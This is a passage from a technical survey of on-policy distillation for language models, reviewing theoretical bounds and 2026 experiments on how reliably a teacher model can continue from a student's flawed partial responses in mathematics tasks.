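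The theorems assume that the noise rate η is the same at every history, so the teacher errs as often after a student's mistake as it does on its own histories. Only the noise distribution ν may vary. This is a serious limit, because a teacher that gets worse outside its support could reverse the comparison between recorded runs and queries. Suppose the noise rate is 0.01 on the teacher's histories and 0.9 on the student's. For a task of 100 steps, the factor for recorded runs is 2.8, and the factor for queries would be 100. This calculation is rough because neither theorem covers two rates, and a student's histories become more like the expert's as it improves. Sriraman and colleagues list noise that targets particular tokens as an open question.

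One of their results does extend to varying noise at a price. It covers a deterministic expert when the learner knows neither η nor ν. If no action receives more than probability ρ from the noise and η is at most α, the number of runs needed is of order

log|Π| / ( ε (1 − α(1 + ρ))² ),

provided that α(1 + ρ) is below 1. A noise rate that varies but never exceeds α is equivalent to a constant rate α with noise that sometimes happens to choose the right action. Setting ρ to 1 allows for this, and the bound then holds whenever α is below one half. It charges every history at the worst rate, with a factor of 25 at α = 0.4. It gives no guarantee if the teacher could be wrong more than half the time at some histories.

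Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, use a more useful model of noise, in which the noise depends on the teacher's margin at each state. The margin is the teacher's probability for its most likely action minus its probability for the runner-up. The student tries to match a noiseless expert that always takes the teacher's most likely action. With two actions, a label matches that action 90% of the time when the margin is 0.8, and 51% of the time when it is 0.02.

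These bounds depend on how often the noiseless expert visits states with a small margin. States that only the student visits do not add to this count, however noisy the teacher is there. Such a guarantee is possible because, as in the first-error argument, a student that acts correctly along the expert's path never leaves it, so the labels on that path matter most.

When margins on the path are small, the student makes more extra errors and needs more queries. In a one-step version of the problem, with a finite set of candidate models and a margin that never falls below m, the extra errors grow as 1/m and the number of queries as 1/m². Reducing the margin from 0.8 to 0.02 therefore multiplies the errors by 40 and the queries by 1,600. Sekhari and colleagues also prove that, when labels are noisy, learning from recorded demonstrations alone can require exponentially more data than querying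 does as H grows.

Of these theorems, theirs comes closest to describing a teacher that is accurate on the histories it often produces and poor on others. It still assumes that the candidate models include the true one, so that the student can eventually stay on the expert's path. The guarantee doesn't require the teacher to help a student recover, so it is of little use for a student that keeps leaving the path.

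### Students that cannot copy the teacher

A student that cannot represent its teacher, a case theorists call misspecification, keeps producing histories that the teacher never would, even after training. The teacher's behaviour on those histories therefore affects the final result.

Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, ask how close a learner can get to the best student available. Let K be the reverse KL from student to teacher, added up over the steps of one student rollout, and let L be its average. If L* is the lowest L that any available student achieves, their algorithm returns a student with

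L ≤ C · B · ( L* + log(|Π| / δ) / T )

after T episodes, with probability at least 1 − δ, where C is a fixed constant. The bound requires E[K²] ≤ B · E[K] for every available student, which prevents rare rollouts with an enormous K from dominating the average. The teacher must reveal its full distribution at each history.

The bound depends on the horizon H through B, which can be as large as HG if the reverse KL at one step never exceeds G. A teacher that gives every token at least a one-in-a-million chance has G = 13.8, so over 2,000 tokens B can reach 27,600. With an L* of 0.001, the guarantee would then be about 28C. The true B may be far smaller, because the condition concerns averages and not the worst token. But Liu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no learner can improve on the order of B in the sampling term. They also prove that no learner can improve on it in the L*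 term while keeping the best sampling term.

### How common objectives can prefer the wrong student

Liu and colleagues also prove that the usual way of choosing a student can fail. DAgger and OPD score a new student on histories that earlier students produced, which may include histories the new student would almost never produce.

In an invented two-step task, the teacher goes to a side state X in 1% of runs. Student A goes there equally often but matches the teacher poorly once there, with a reverse KL of 8. Student B copies the teacher perfectly at X but goes there in 90% of runs.

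| | Loss at first step | Loss at X | Average loss on A's rollouts | Average loss on B's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 0 | 8 | 0.08 | 7.20 |
| Student B | 3.82 | 0 | 3.82 | 3.82 |

Each student's true L is its loss on its own rollouts, so A is much better. But if training starts from B, the rollouts visit X so often that A looks worse. The learner keeps B, collects more of B's rollouts and makes the same choice again. In the version Liu and colleagues analyse, this happens with constant probability after a random start, even though an almost perfect student is available.

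To correct for this, they divide the new student's occupancy at each history by the occupancy of the student that produced the rollout, and multiply the loss there by this ratio or by 1, whichever is smaller. At X the ratio is 0.01/0.9, which brings A's average loss on B's rollouts back down to 0.08. They also cap the total loss of a rollout at 1, then use the resulting losses to shift weight between candidates.

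The failure proof covers methods that choose the best candidate from scratch each round, whereas OPD makes small changes to one network. A flexible network starting from B could correct its first step and keep its good behaviour at X. The example is a reason for caution when students have limited capacity, but it does not prove that OPD usually fails. The remedy is also limited because it scores every policy the student could represent, and Liu and colleagues leave a practical version to future work.

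### The teacher's full distribution or one probability

Many OPD implementations use only the teacher's probability for the token that the student sampled. Liu and colleagues show that this can require far more data than the full distribution. In the worst case, the error from limited data increases by a factor of about

min( number of actions, |Π|, e^B ),

up to a logarithm. Here B has a stronger meaning: no student may give any complete run more than e^B times the probability that the teacher gives it. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the penalty can exceed 10,000, ignoring constants. It arises because a student that never samples the teacher's preferred token never learns that the teacher prefers it. The penalty assumes preferences that earlier queries do little to reveal, and a language model that generalizes between similar histories may do much better.

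Recorded teacher runs avoid the problem, because tokens the teacher gives higher probability appear in them more often. Under the same stronger condition, a method that uses only recorded runs and the probabilities of their tokens achieves the bound above, with the stronger definition of B. If a student gives each token at most 1.05 times the teacher's probability, this B is at most 98 for 2,000 tokens.

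So a student's limited capacity does not by itself make its own histories a better source of training data. This is consistent with the exponential advantage of querying a noisy teacher, because Sriraman and colleagues measure success against a clean expert hidden behind the noise, while Liu and colleagues treat the teacher's actual distribution as correct everywhere. In Liu and colleagues' analysis, a student therefore incurs no loss when it faithfully copies a bad distribution at an unusual history.

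### Different objectives for teacher text and student text

Training on the teacher's text usually minimizes forward KL, and on-policy distillation usually minimizes reverse KL. In *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, Di, Li and colleagues (2026) derive the target of each objective when several teachers train one student. For forward KL, the target is a weighted average of the teachers' probabilities for complete responses. For reverse KL, it is the weighted geometric mean of those probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1.

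The two targets also weight the teachers differently at a given history. Under forward KL, a teacher's weight is the probability that it generated the history, so a teacher has little influence on histories far outside its support. Under reverse KL, the weights depend only on the prompt. Suppose two teachers start with equal weights and the student's history is 99 times as probable under one of them. That teacher's weight becomes 0.99 under forward KL but stays at 0.5 under reverse KL.

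Reverse KL does better when the other teacher is merely uninformed. In an example with ten possible responses, an expert with weight 0.9 gives the only correct one a probability of 0.99. If the other teacher chooses at random, the correct response has a probability of 0.98 under the reverse-KL target and 0.90 under the forward-KL target. Di and colleagues suggest that this could explain why OPD causes less forgetting than fine-tuning on teacher text.

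A misleading teacher has the opposite effect. The forward-KL target can't fall below 0.89 here, because the expert alone contributes that much. The reverse-KL target has no such floor, and drops to about one half when the other teacher gives the correct response a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. In a 1,000-token response, lowering the probability of each token by an average of 4% is enough to produce a number that small.

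Length can also change which first token is most likely under the reverse-KL target. In another of their examples, the expert chooses the correct first token with probability 0.99, then continues confidently after it and at random after the wrong one. A second teacher with weight 0.1 always chooses at random. The geometric mean shifts probability towards the wrong first token because that token's probability is spread over many continuations. The correct first token has probability 0.98 in a one-token task and 0.85 with 40 tokens, and from 68 tokens onwards the wrong one is more likely. Under forward KL, the correct first token has probability 0.94 at every length.

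This reversal occurs with the objective for complete responses. The common form of OPD counts only the immediate token and holds the histories fixed, so it gives the correct first token a probability of 0.98 in this example, regardless of length. The result applies more directly to methods that credit each token with the scores of later ones.

The analysis requires at least two teachers. Di and colleagues extend it to a single teacher by counting the initial student as a second one, which makes sense if the loss includes a term that keeps the student close to its starting point. Plain OPD has no such term. Di and colleagues don't test the predictions on language models, but they do connect the choice of divergence to a teacher's unreliability on unfamiliar prompts. Their account doesn't cover histories that become unfamiliar partway through a response to an ordinary prompt, which can happen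 in OPD.

### The bounds side by side

| Result | Assumption on the teacher | Assumption on the student | Dependence on horizon | Is error off the teacher's support modelled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, first-error bound | Deterministic | Error rate ε on the teacher's histories | H²ε | No, it assumes the worst loss there |
| DAgger, Ross and colleagues | Recovery cost at most u | Error rate ε on its own histories | uHε | Indirectly, through u |
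| Behaviour cloning with log loss, Foster and colleagues | Deterministic | Can represent the teacher | None explicit if total reward is bounded | No |
| Two-term bound, Liao and colleagues | None | Bounded loss against the ideal target | Sum over steps | Yes, but the error is unobservable |
| Recorded runs, Sriraman and colleagues | Clean expert plus noise at a constant rate η | Can represent the clean expert | (1 − η)^−(H+2) with domination | No |
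| Queries, Sriraman and colleagues | Clean expert plus noise at a constant rate η | Can represent the clean expert | None for a deterministic expert under mild noise, up to H² in general | No, except at the worst rate |
| Margin bound, Sekhari and colleagues | Clear margin on the noiseless expert's states | Candidate models include the true one | Exponential for recorded runs, avoided by queries | Yes, the noise there can be arbitrary |
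| Reverse-KL bound, Liu and colleagues | Correct by definition; gives student text enough probability | May be unable to represent the teacher | Through B, up to order H | No |
| Several teachers, Di and colleagues | Bounded log-probability ratios to a reference, for reverse KL | Can represent any distribution | Up to exponential in the basic learning bound | For unfamiliar prompts only |

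## Measuring whether the teacher can continue from the student's work

In the performance difference lemma, a teacher's reliability on student text is its chance of finishing correctly when it continues from that text. Five groups published measurements of this chance in 2026, all on mathematics, and all found that it falls over the course of at least some student responses. The cause is harder to establish, because part of the fall would occur with any teacher that is better than its student.

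### The continuation protocol

The experiments share a simple procedure:

1. The student writes a complete response to a problem with a known answer.
2. The experimenter keeps the first part, say half of the tokens, and discards the rest.
3. The teacher receives the problem and the partial response, as if it had written that text itself, and continues to a final answer.
4. A program compares the answer with the reference and scores it 1 or 0.
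5. The teacher continues several more times from the same cut, and the experimenter averages the scores over continuations and problems.

If the experimenter keeps none of the student's response, the result is the teacher's standalone accuracy. If the experimenter keeps all of it, the student has already given its answer, so the result is the student's accuracy. Averaged over all of the student's responses, continuation accuracy must therefore fall from the teacher's level to the student's between the first token and the last. The useful information is where this fall happens, because a teacher that recovers well keeps most of its lead until late in the response, while one that recovers badly loses it early.

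Zu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *O2PD*, ran the test in both directions on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Alone, their 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher solved 85.8% and their 1.7-billion-parameter student 73.8%. The teacher's accuracy fell as it inherited more student text, and the student's rose as it inherited more teacher text. They conclude that the teacher's guidance is more reliable early in a response. But both trends follow from the endpoints, because a model that inherits a complete response gets the other model's score, which is 73.8% for the teacher and 85.8% for the student.

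A model that resumes its own text keeps its standalone accuracy if the cut always comes after a fixed number of tokens. Its accuracy can change if the cut comes at a fraction of the final length, because the position of the cut then depends on how the attempt turned out. Suppose half of a model's attempts are two lines long and correct, the other half are ten lines long and wrong, and all begin with the same line. Its standalone accuracy is 50%. A cut at the halfway point leaves one line of each short attempt, from which half of new continuations succeed, and five lines of each long attempt, from which none do. Continuation accuracy is then 25%, even though the model wrote all the text. Wrong answers are often longer, so experiments that cut at a fraction of the response may overstate the effect of student text.

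### Two teachers on competition problems

Zhang and colleagues measured two teachers on five sets of competition problems. They used one student response per problem and 16 teacher continuations from each point where the response was cut. Qwen3-4B continued from responses by Qwen3-4B-Base, a model of the same size without the later training. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B continued from responses by its 1.5-billion-parameter counterpart. The table also shows each teacher after extra training on student histories.

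| Share of student response kept | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B, adapted | DeepSeek 7B | DeepSeek 7B, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.99 | 54.39 | 46.63 | 49.14 |
| 25% | 32.76 | 50.46 | 40.32 | 44.80 |
| 50% | 28.91 | 49.88 | 37.08 | 43.36 |
| 75% | 24.82 | 48.56 | 37.73 | 44.34 |
| 90% | 22.36 | 47.68 | 36.51 | 43.83 |
| Student alone | 12.49 | 12.49 | 29.58 | 29.58 |

The original Qwen3-4B leads its student by 48.5 points from the prompt alone, by 20.3 points after a quarter of the student's response and by 9.9 points after 90% of it. The DeepSeek teacher's lead shrinks more slowly, from 17.1 to 10.7 to 6.9 points. Each problem supplies only one student response, so an average in the table could easily be off by 3 points. That is far less than Qwen3-4B's fall but more than the differences between the DeepSeek teacher's averages at the last three cuts.

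Zhang and colleagues derived the student's flat line rather than measuring it, and the line is exact only for cuts at a fixed token count. Their experiment also lacked a control with the teacher's own histories.

Much of the large early loss for Qwen3-4B may come from a mismatch in format rather than from student errors. Qwen3 models can answer directly or write a long exploratory draft first, which is called thinking mode, and the student's text may have led the teacher to answer in the student's direct style. With thinking disabled, Zu and colleagues' Qwen3-4B averaged 23.3% on AIME24, AIME25 and HMMT25, three of the five sets. Zhang and colleagues' Qwen3-4B averaged 60.2% on the same three from the prompt, which suggests that it was thinking, and 27.4% after a quarter of a base model's response. The DeepSeek models both write long drafts, and their loss over the first quarter was only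 6.3 points. If this explanation is right, the size of the loss would depend heavily on which models a developer pairs.

### Correct and incorrect responses

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* avoids that mismatch, since neither its teacher nor its students generate a thinking trace before answering. The teacher was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, and the main student was Qwen3-1.7B after 80 steps of on-policy distillation. The researchers drew 150 correct and 150 incorrect responses from the student's answers to 900 problems and cut each response at the paragraph breaks nearest to every eighth of its length. Each model then generated 16 continuations from each cut.

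The teacher's continuation accuracy never dropped below 0.93 along correct responses. It fell from 0.82 to 0.29 along the 85 incorrect responses to problems the teacher usually solved from the prompt, and from 0.14 to 0.05 along the other 65 incorrect responses, which were to problems it usually failed.

The correct responses make it unlikely that length alone, or the fact that a student wrote the text, causes the fall. They are an imperfect control because they came from easier problems. Starting from the prompt, the student solved those problems 81% of the time, compared with 34% for the problems behind the 85 incorrect responses.

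The student's own continuations help show whether the teacher fails because the text is unfamiliar or because it contains errors. On the 85 incorrect responses, the student's accuracy fell by 71%, from 0.34 to 0.10, and the teacher's fell by 65%. The student's own text cannot be unfamiliar to it, so its drop must come from the mistakes in the text and from the researchers' choice of responses already known to have failed. The same two causes could account for much of the teacher's drop. A stricter test would have the teacher continue its own failed attempts at the same problems, where its accuracy would also have to reach zero by the end. None of the five studies reports that test.

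Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used the same split in *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* and found that continuation accuracy fell markedly along incorrect responses but stayed level or rose along correct ones. They tested Qwen3 models of several sizes on four sets of mathematics problems. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model as the student but has extra information in its prompt, such as a reference solution. Their teacher failed more often on longer incorrect histories despite this extra information, so a lack of ability is an unlikely explanation.

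### Following an error and recognizing it

A teacher can fail after a student's mistake either by adopting the mistake or by making a different one. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision*, the share of the teacher's continuations that ended in the student's wrong answer rose from 1% at the prompt to 35% at the last cut. Among failed continuations, it rose from 8% to 50%. The teacher rarely reached that answer without the student's text, so it was probably following the student's error.

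The pattern was weaker with a 0.6-billion-parameter student. The teacher's accuracy fell from 0.89 to 0.38, but only 15% of its continuations ended in the student's answer, about a quarter of the failures. The other failures may still have started from the student's mistake and gone wrong again later.

The teacher could still point to errors that it failed to correct. It had no reference answer in this test, yet a second model judged 73% of its listed errors valid where continuation accuracy was below 0.2 and 74% where accuracy was at least 0.8. But every text in the test came from a failed response, so errors were common, and a teacher that flagged steps freely would often have been right.

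About a third of all training tokens followed histories from which the teacher rarely succeeded. Incorrect responses contained 61% of the training tokens, and 53% of those followed a cut where continuation accuracy was below 0.2. Some of this was due to hard problems rather than student errors. The 65 responses to problems that the teacher usually failed made up 43% of the incorrect sample, and continuation accuracy was probably below 0.2 for most of their tokens, even from the start. If these responses were about as long as the others, they could account for most of the 53%.

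### Does unfamiliar text make recovery harder?

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, sorted failed responses by how unusual they were for the teacher, measured by perplexity, exp(−(1/n) Σ log π_T). A response's perplexity is the inverse of the teacher's geometric mean probability per token over its n tokens. That mean was about 0.74 in the lowest-perplexity quarter of responses and 0.50 in the highest-perplexity quarter. The student was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the teacher was Skywork-OR1-7B, and the 2,000 problems came from the DeepMath collection. The table gives the share of correct answers over four continuations from each cut.

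| Share of failed response kept | Lowest perplexity | Second quarter | Third quarter | Highest perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64.9 | 59.7 | 54.0 | 45.4 |
| 40% | 55.8 | 53.2 | 50.1 | 40.2 |
| 60% | 44.8 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 34.5 |
| 80% | 35.8 | 35.3 | 32.6 | 28.6 |

At every cut, the teacher recovered more often from responses to which it assigned higher probability. The gap was largest at the shortest cut, 19.5 points, and shrank to 7.2 points as the teacher was given more of the response. Zheng and colleagues conclude that high perplexity identifies degraded text that disrupts the teacher, but if so, the gap should widen with more of that text. A simpler explanation is that the high-perplexity responses came from harder problems, on which the teacher would also have done worse from the prompt alone. The experiment can't rule this out because it didn't test the teacher from the prompt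 alone or include any correct responses.

Recovery rates may also overstate the teacher's ability to recover on some of these problems. One example in the paper is whether the perimeter of the Mandelbrot set is finite or infinite. With only two possible answers, a teacher can be right just by rejecting the student's wrong one.

The following table summarizes the measurements, with accuracies in percent.

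| Study | Teacher and student | Problems | Comparison available | Teacher's continuation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-4B-Base | Five competition sets | Adapted teacher on the same text | 61 from the prompt, 22 at 90% |
| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek 7B, DeepSeek 1.5B | Five competition sets | Adapted teacher on the same text | 47 from the prompt, 37 at 90% |
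| *Recovering Reliable Supervision* | Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Qwen3-1.7B | DAPO-Math-17k | Correct responses; teacher's success from the prompt; student's continuations | At least 93 on correct; 82 to 29 on incorrect if usually solvable |
| *Recovering Reliable Supervision* | Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Qwen3-0.6B | DAPO-Math-17k | As above | 89 to 38 on incorrect if usually solvable |
| Zheng and colleagues | Skywork 7B, DeepSeek 1.5B | DeepMath | Perplexity quarters, failed responses only | 65 to 36 (lowest), 45 to 29 (highest), from 20% to 80% |
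| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3 with privileged information, same model without | Four mathematics sets | Correct responses | Falls on incorrect, level or rising on correct |
| Zu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-1.7B | MATH500 | Student continuing teacher text | Falls from 86 |

### Training less where the teacher does badly

If the teacher's targets are poor where its continuations fail, a student should benefit from training less on those histories. SCOPE, a method from Zheng and colleagues, weights each failed response by the inverse of its perplexity under the teacher, relative to other failed responses to the same problem. On correct responses, the student reinforces its own text, with most weight on solutions it found improbable. The student averaged 55.2 over six benchmarks, against 52.3 for ordinary OPD, but the comparison is uneven because SCOPE trained on eight responses per problem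 and OPD on one. Reversing the teacher weights is a better test, and it lowered the student's AIME24 score from 42.7 to 38.6. The weights are mild, since a response at the average perplexity of the lowest quarter gets only 1.75 times the weight of one at the average of the highest quarter.

Zu and colleagues applied the loss only to the first fifth of each response. With both ordinary OPD and their own divergence, this did better than training on every token, and training on only the last fifth did worst. Better targets early on could explain this, but they also found that the teacher and student disagreed most near the start, so the student had more to learn from the early tokens. The full O2PD method also changes the loss, and it raised average scores by 1.9 to 5.3 points over OPD for three pairs of models. These gains may be slightly inflated because each method's score comes from its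 best checkpoint.

Wang and colleagues train on all of each correct response, but on incorrect ones only up to a common cutoff, which they estimate from the teacher's entropy. All three methods leave the teacher's behaviour unchanged. Changing it tests more directly whether that behaviour limits the student.

### Training the teacher on student histories

Student-Prefix Teacher Adaptation (SPTA), a method from Zhang and colleagues, trains the teacher to continue the student's partial responses before distillation. The initial student writes four responses to each problem. SPTA keeps one at random and cuts it at a random point between 1% and 90% of its length. The teacher writes eight continuations from that point, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of those that reach the right answer. Only the teacher's tokens count toward the loss, so the teacher doesn't learn to imitate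 the student's text. The adapted teacher then stays fixed while the student trains by ordinary OPD.

Adaptation largely removed the decline. When the teachers continued from 90% of the student's response, accuracy rose from 22.4% to 47.7% for Qwen3-4B and from 36.5% to 43.8% for the DeepSeek teacher. The nearly flat curves suggest that the adapted teachers may often abandon the student's work and start again, which the reward permits. Adaptation also lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from the prompt alone by 6.6 points, but raised the DeepSeek teacher's by 2.5 points.

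As a control, Zhang and colleagues trained another copy of each of these teachers with the same amount of reinforcement learning from the bare prompt. The students' average scores over the five benchmarks were as follows.

| Teacher → student | Before | OPD | Teacher trained from prompts | Teacher trained on student histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B → Qwen3-4B-Base | 12.49 | 31.52 | 31.97 | 35.30 |
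| DeepSeek 7B → DeepSeek 1.5B | 29.58 | 30.20 | 32.36 | 33.23 |
| JustRL 1.5B → DeepSeek 1.5B | 29.58 | 41.97 | – | 42.79 |

The first row is the best evidence that a teacher's behaviour on student histories matters in itself. The student gained 3.8 points even though its teacher had become worse at solving problems alone, and extra training from prompts produced almost none of that gain. In the second row, ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for 2.2 of the 3.0 points. The remaining 0.9 points and the 0.8-point gain in the third row could be due to chance, because Zhang and colleagues ran each setting only once.

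Continuation accuracy was still a poor predictor of how much the student improved. Averaged over the four cuts, adaptation raised it by 21.9 points for Qwen3-4B and 6.2 points for the DeepSeek teacher, yet the two students improved by similar amounts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that OPD stalled in the second pairing because the teacher's lead on student histories was small. But in the first pairing the lead was also only 9.9 points at the last cut, and OPD raised the student by 19 points. That student ended at 31.5%, above the original teacher's accuracy of 28.9% when continuing from the midpoint of the initial student's responses. A teacher that usually fails when continuing from late in a response can evidently still improve the student substantially, perhaps through its targets at earlier tokens.

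Adaptation also takes a lot of computation. The teacher makes five passes over the problems and writes eight continuations for each, while the student makes one pass and writes four responses for each, so adaptation uses about ten times as many generated texts as distillation. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the same computation would help more if used for longer distillation or for reinforcement learning on the student. A second round, with new histories from the improved student, raised the student's average to 36.6, but it also trained both models for longer. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* trains its teacher in a similar way.

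### Showing the teacher a critique

CriticOPD, the method in *Recovering Reliable Supervision*, changes the teacher's context and keeps its parameters fixed. When a student response fails, the teacher receives the reference answer and writes a critique that lists the errors with a short correction for each. The student keeps its text through the paragraph containing the last listed error, reads the critique and the answer, and writes a new ending. The teacher scores the new ending with the critique in its context, and the student trains on that ending without the critique. For correct responses, the student trains with ordinary OPD.

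The rewrite improved both models' chances of success. With the critique in view, the teacher's accuracy rose from 14% to 67%. The student's accuracy at the same point rose from 3% to 16% even though it could not see the critique, so the new text was itself better. The researchers had chosen responses along which the teacher's accuracy started at 50% or more and then dropped below 50%, which biases the figure for the originals downward.

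To see how the teacher's targets change, the researchers compared two 64-token continuations at each of 132 cut points, one that carried on the error and one that corrected it. The average OPD signal per token was higher for the correction, by 0.24 without the critique and by 1.47 with it. The 0.24 difference adds up to about 15 over the 64 tokens, although the researchers describe it as barely separating the two continuations. Even without the critique, then, the signal pushed the student towards the correction, though the teacher itself would probably have followed the error.

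CriticOPD raised the average score on six benchmarks from 50.1 to 54.7 for the 1.7-billion-parameter student and from 34.8 to 38.9 for the smaller one, with three training runs each. The researchers then tested variants of the method, with one run each.

| Variant for the 1.7B student | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 54.57 |
| Critique without the reference answer | 53.72 |
| Generic message that the solution contains errors | 53.11 |
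| As in the second row, but the teacher writes the new ending | 53.06 |
| As in the second row, but the teacher scores without the critique | 52.53 |
| Ordinary OPD | 50.18 |
| Reference answer without a critique | 48.67 |

Removing the critique from the teacher's context during scoring reduces the second row's gain over OPD from 3.5 points to 2.3. In a comparison averaged over three runs, it reduced the gain from 4.6 points to 2.2. More reliable scoring seems to explain between a third and a half of the improvement. The rest came with the rewritten text, even when the teacher scored it without the critique.

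The generic message, which was only an instruction to check and redo the reasoning, gave two thirds of the full gain, although the critique still determined where the rewrite began. This gain fits the finding that the teacher can recognize errors it would otherwise follow, since it may mostly need a prompt to look for them.

CriticOPD's advantage over OPD depends on how long responses are allowed to be. Its student averaged 10,200 tokens per response, nearly twice as many as the OPD student. If responses over 16,384 tokens count as wrong, the advantage shrinks from 4.6 points to 0.3. Among students that wrote responses of similar length, the critique still helped, but only when they could use up to 32,768 tokens.

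The student trained with CriticOPD was also slightly better at recovering from mistakes than the one trained with OPD. On OlympiadBench, both continued from the same partial responses, written by the initial student. When the partial response was incorrect, the CriticOPD student succeeded 2.3 percentage points more often on average, and about 4 points more often at the two latest cutoffs. When it was correct, the two students did equally well.

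CriticOPD keeps the training histories close to those the student meets in use, which is the other concern in the two-term bound. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the student's internal states in training from those in ordinary use. If the classifier's accuracy is a on equal numbers of each, the total variation distance between them is at least 2a − 1. This lower bound was 0.05 for both OPD and CriticOPD, 0.19 when the teacher took over parts of the response, and 0.29 for solutions written by the teacher. The takeover method still scored 53.7, well above OPD, so the distance alone didn't determine the outcome.

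### When extra information makes a worse teacher

A critique or reference solution is privileged context, information that the teacher has during training but the student will not have in use. It helps the teacher recover from almost any token, so it can raise continuation accuracy without improving the student's training targets.

Among the variants above, a student that rewrote its solutions given only the reference answer scored 1.5 points below ordinary OPD. The researchers suggest that it learned to state answers without deriving them. Giving the teacher the answer while it scored ordinary student responses raised the average by 0.9 points for the larger student and 1.8 for the smaller one.

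The risk may be greater for models that think before answering. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kaur, Ri and colleagues, *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, as finding that privileged context can degrade such models by disturbing the training signal where they choose between lines of reasoning or correct themselves. A likely reason is that a teacher with the solution can reach the answer without exploring or double-checking, so it would give low probability to the tokens an unaided student uses to catch its mistakes.

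Ordinary self-distillation with privileged information does not always harm the student. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, it raised Qwen3-1.7B's average on three competition sets from 37.1 to 42.3. The model appears to have had thinking enabled, because it started at 51.5% on AIME24, while Zu and colleagues measured 8.3% for the same model with thinking disabled. The evidence that CriticOPD works comes only from students that answer directly, and its developers list thinking models among the cases still to test.

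## What happens to the token-level training signal

In on-policy distillation, the teacher never takes over generation from the student, so a teacher that could not finish a solution harms training only if its next-token probabilities mislead the student. Several studies from 2026 examined these probabilities, and most conclude that the training signal deteriorates late in a response. But the studies measured different kinds of deterioration, and some of their results conflict.

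### How the teacher's distribution enters the gradient

With the signal r(y) = log π_T(y | h) − log π_S(y | h), a gradient step on the reverse KL changes the student's internal score for token y in proportion to

π_S(y | h) × ( r(y) + KL ),

where KL is the reverse KL at h. The average of r over the student's choices is −KL, so a token's score rises if its signal is above average and falls if it is below. The teacher affects the update only through r, and the factor π_S keeps the change small for tokens the student rarely chooses.

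In the earlier example, a student has made a mistake while adding the numbers from 1 to 40 and would do best to write "Wait". The table gives invented probabilities for this student and three unreliable teachers. Each change in the table is the value of the expression above.

| Next token | Student | Diffuse teacher | Change | Confidently wrong teacher | Change | Teacher with an out-of-reach favourite | Change |
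|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "+" | 0.700 | 0.333 | −0.183 | 0.980 | +0.780 | 0.007 | −0.009 |
| "Wait" | 0.299 | 0.333 | +0.176 | 0.010 | −0.783 | 0.003 | −0.003 |
| "Formula" | 0.001 | 0.333 | +0.006 | 0.010 | +0.003 | 0.990 | +0.011 |

The diffuse teacher gives every token the same probability, so its log-probability is a constant and cancels out of the update. The remaining term depends only on the student and pushes it towards choosing tokens uniformly at random. That happens to help here because the student's most likely token is a bad one, but it would do harm wherever that token was a good one.

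The confidently wrong teacher produces by far the largest update, and it is in the wrong direction. With the third teacher, the reverse KL is 4.59, compared with 0.48 and 0.78 for the other two, yet no score changes by more than 0.011. The student would write "Formula" only once in 1,000 visits to this history, so it learns almost nothing about the token its teacher prefers. Armandpour and colleagues compute the teacher advantage only over tokens that the student sampled often enough, to avoid crediting a teacher for such preferences.

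Forward KL works very differently in the third case because it changes each score in proportion to π_T − π_S, which is +0.989 for "Formula". But pushing a student strongly towards unfamiliar tokens can also be harmful. When Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, trained a student on its own text with forward KL, the student's entropy rose sharply after about 50 updates and its AIME24 score fell towards zero. Sriraman and colleagues, however, successfully used forward KL on student text for school mathematics.

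### Supervision fidelity decay

Liu, Lou and colleagues call the first kind of failure supervision fidelity decay. They define fidelity at a history as the teacher's highest next-token probability and argue that it falls as the student's text gets longer and less like the teacher's.

Their main evidence is a handoff experiment on AIME problems. The student, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, wrote partial responses of various lengths, and the teacher, the 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, completed them. The teacher's accuracy and confidence fell steadily as the student's text got longer. The teacher remained significantly more confident on its own text.

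That control makes it unlikely that length alone lowers confidence. It does not separate the effect of unfamiliar wording from that of mistakes, because the student's text contains more of both. Liu, Lou and colleagues report the control only for confidence, but its average result for accuracy is known in advance.

The teacher's confidence jumped as soon as it took over writing from the student, but the jump was smaller after about 14,000 tokens of student text than after about 2,000. Hou and colleagues saw a similar recovery within a few turns when a teacher took over from a software agent.

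To describe the fall in accuracy, Liu, Lou and colleagues fitted a sigmoid curve,

C(t) = A / (1 + exp(ε(t − t*))) + b,

where t is the length of the student's text in thousands of tokens. They did this for text from the original student and from the same student after OPD. The last column of the table follows from the fitted values.

| Source of the text | Size of drop, A | Steepness, ε | Midpoint, t* | Floor, b | Accuracy at t = 14 |
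|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original student | 0.34 | 0.21 | 7.43 | 0.41 | 48% |
| Student after OPD | 0.55 | 0.26 | 7.04 | 0.23 | 31% |

Both curves fit closely, with R² above 0.997. Liu, Lou and colleagues conclude that training makes the collapse earlier and more abrupt. But the midpoint moved by only 390 tokens, and most of the change is in the floor. Even 48% is about twice the original student's AIME24 score of 24%, so the student could still learn a lot from this teacher after 14,000 tokens.

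The curve may also be lower after training because the mix of problems changes. A better student finishes more problems early, so the responses that still reach 14,000 tokens come increasingly from problems that are hard for the teacher as well. Using the same problems at every length would remove this effect.

### Does the teacher's part of the signal vanish?

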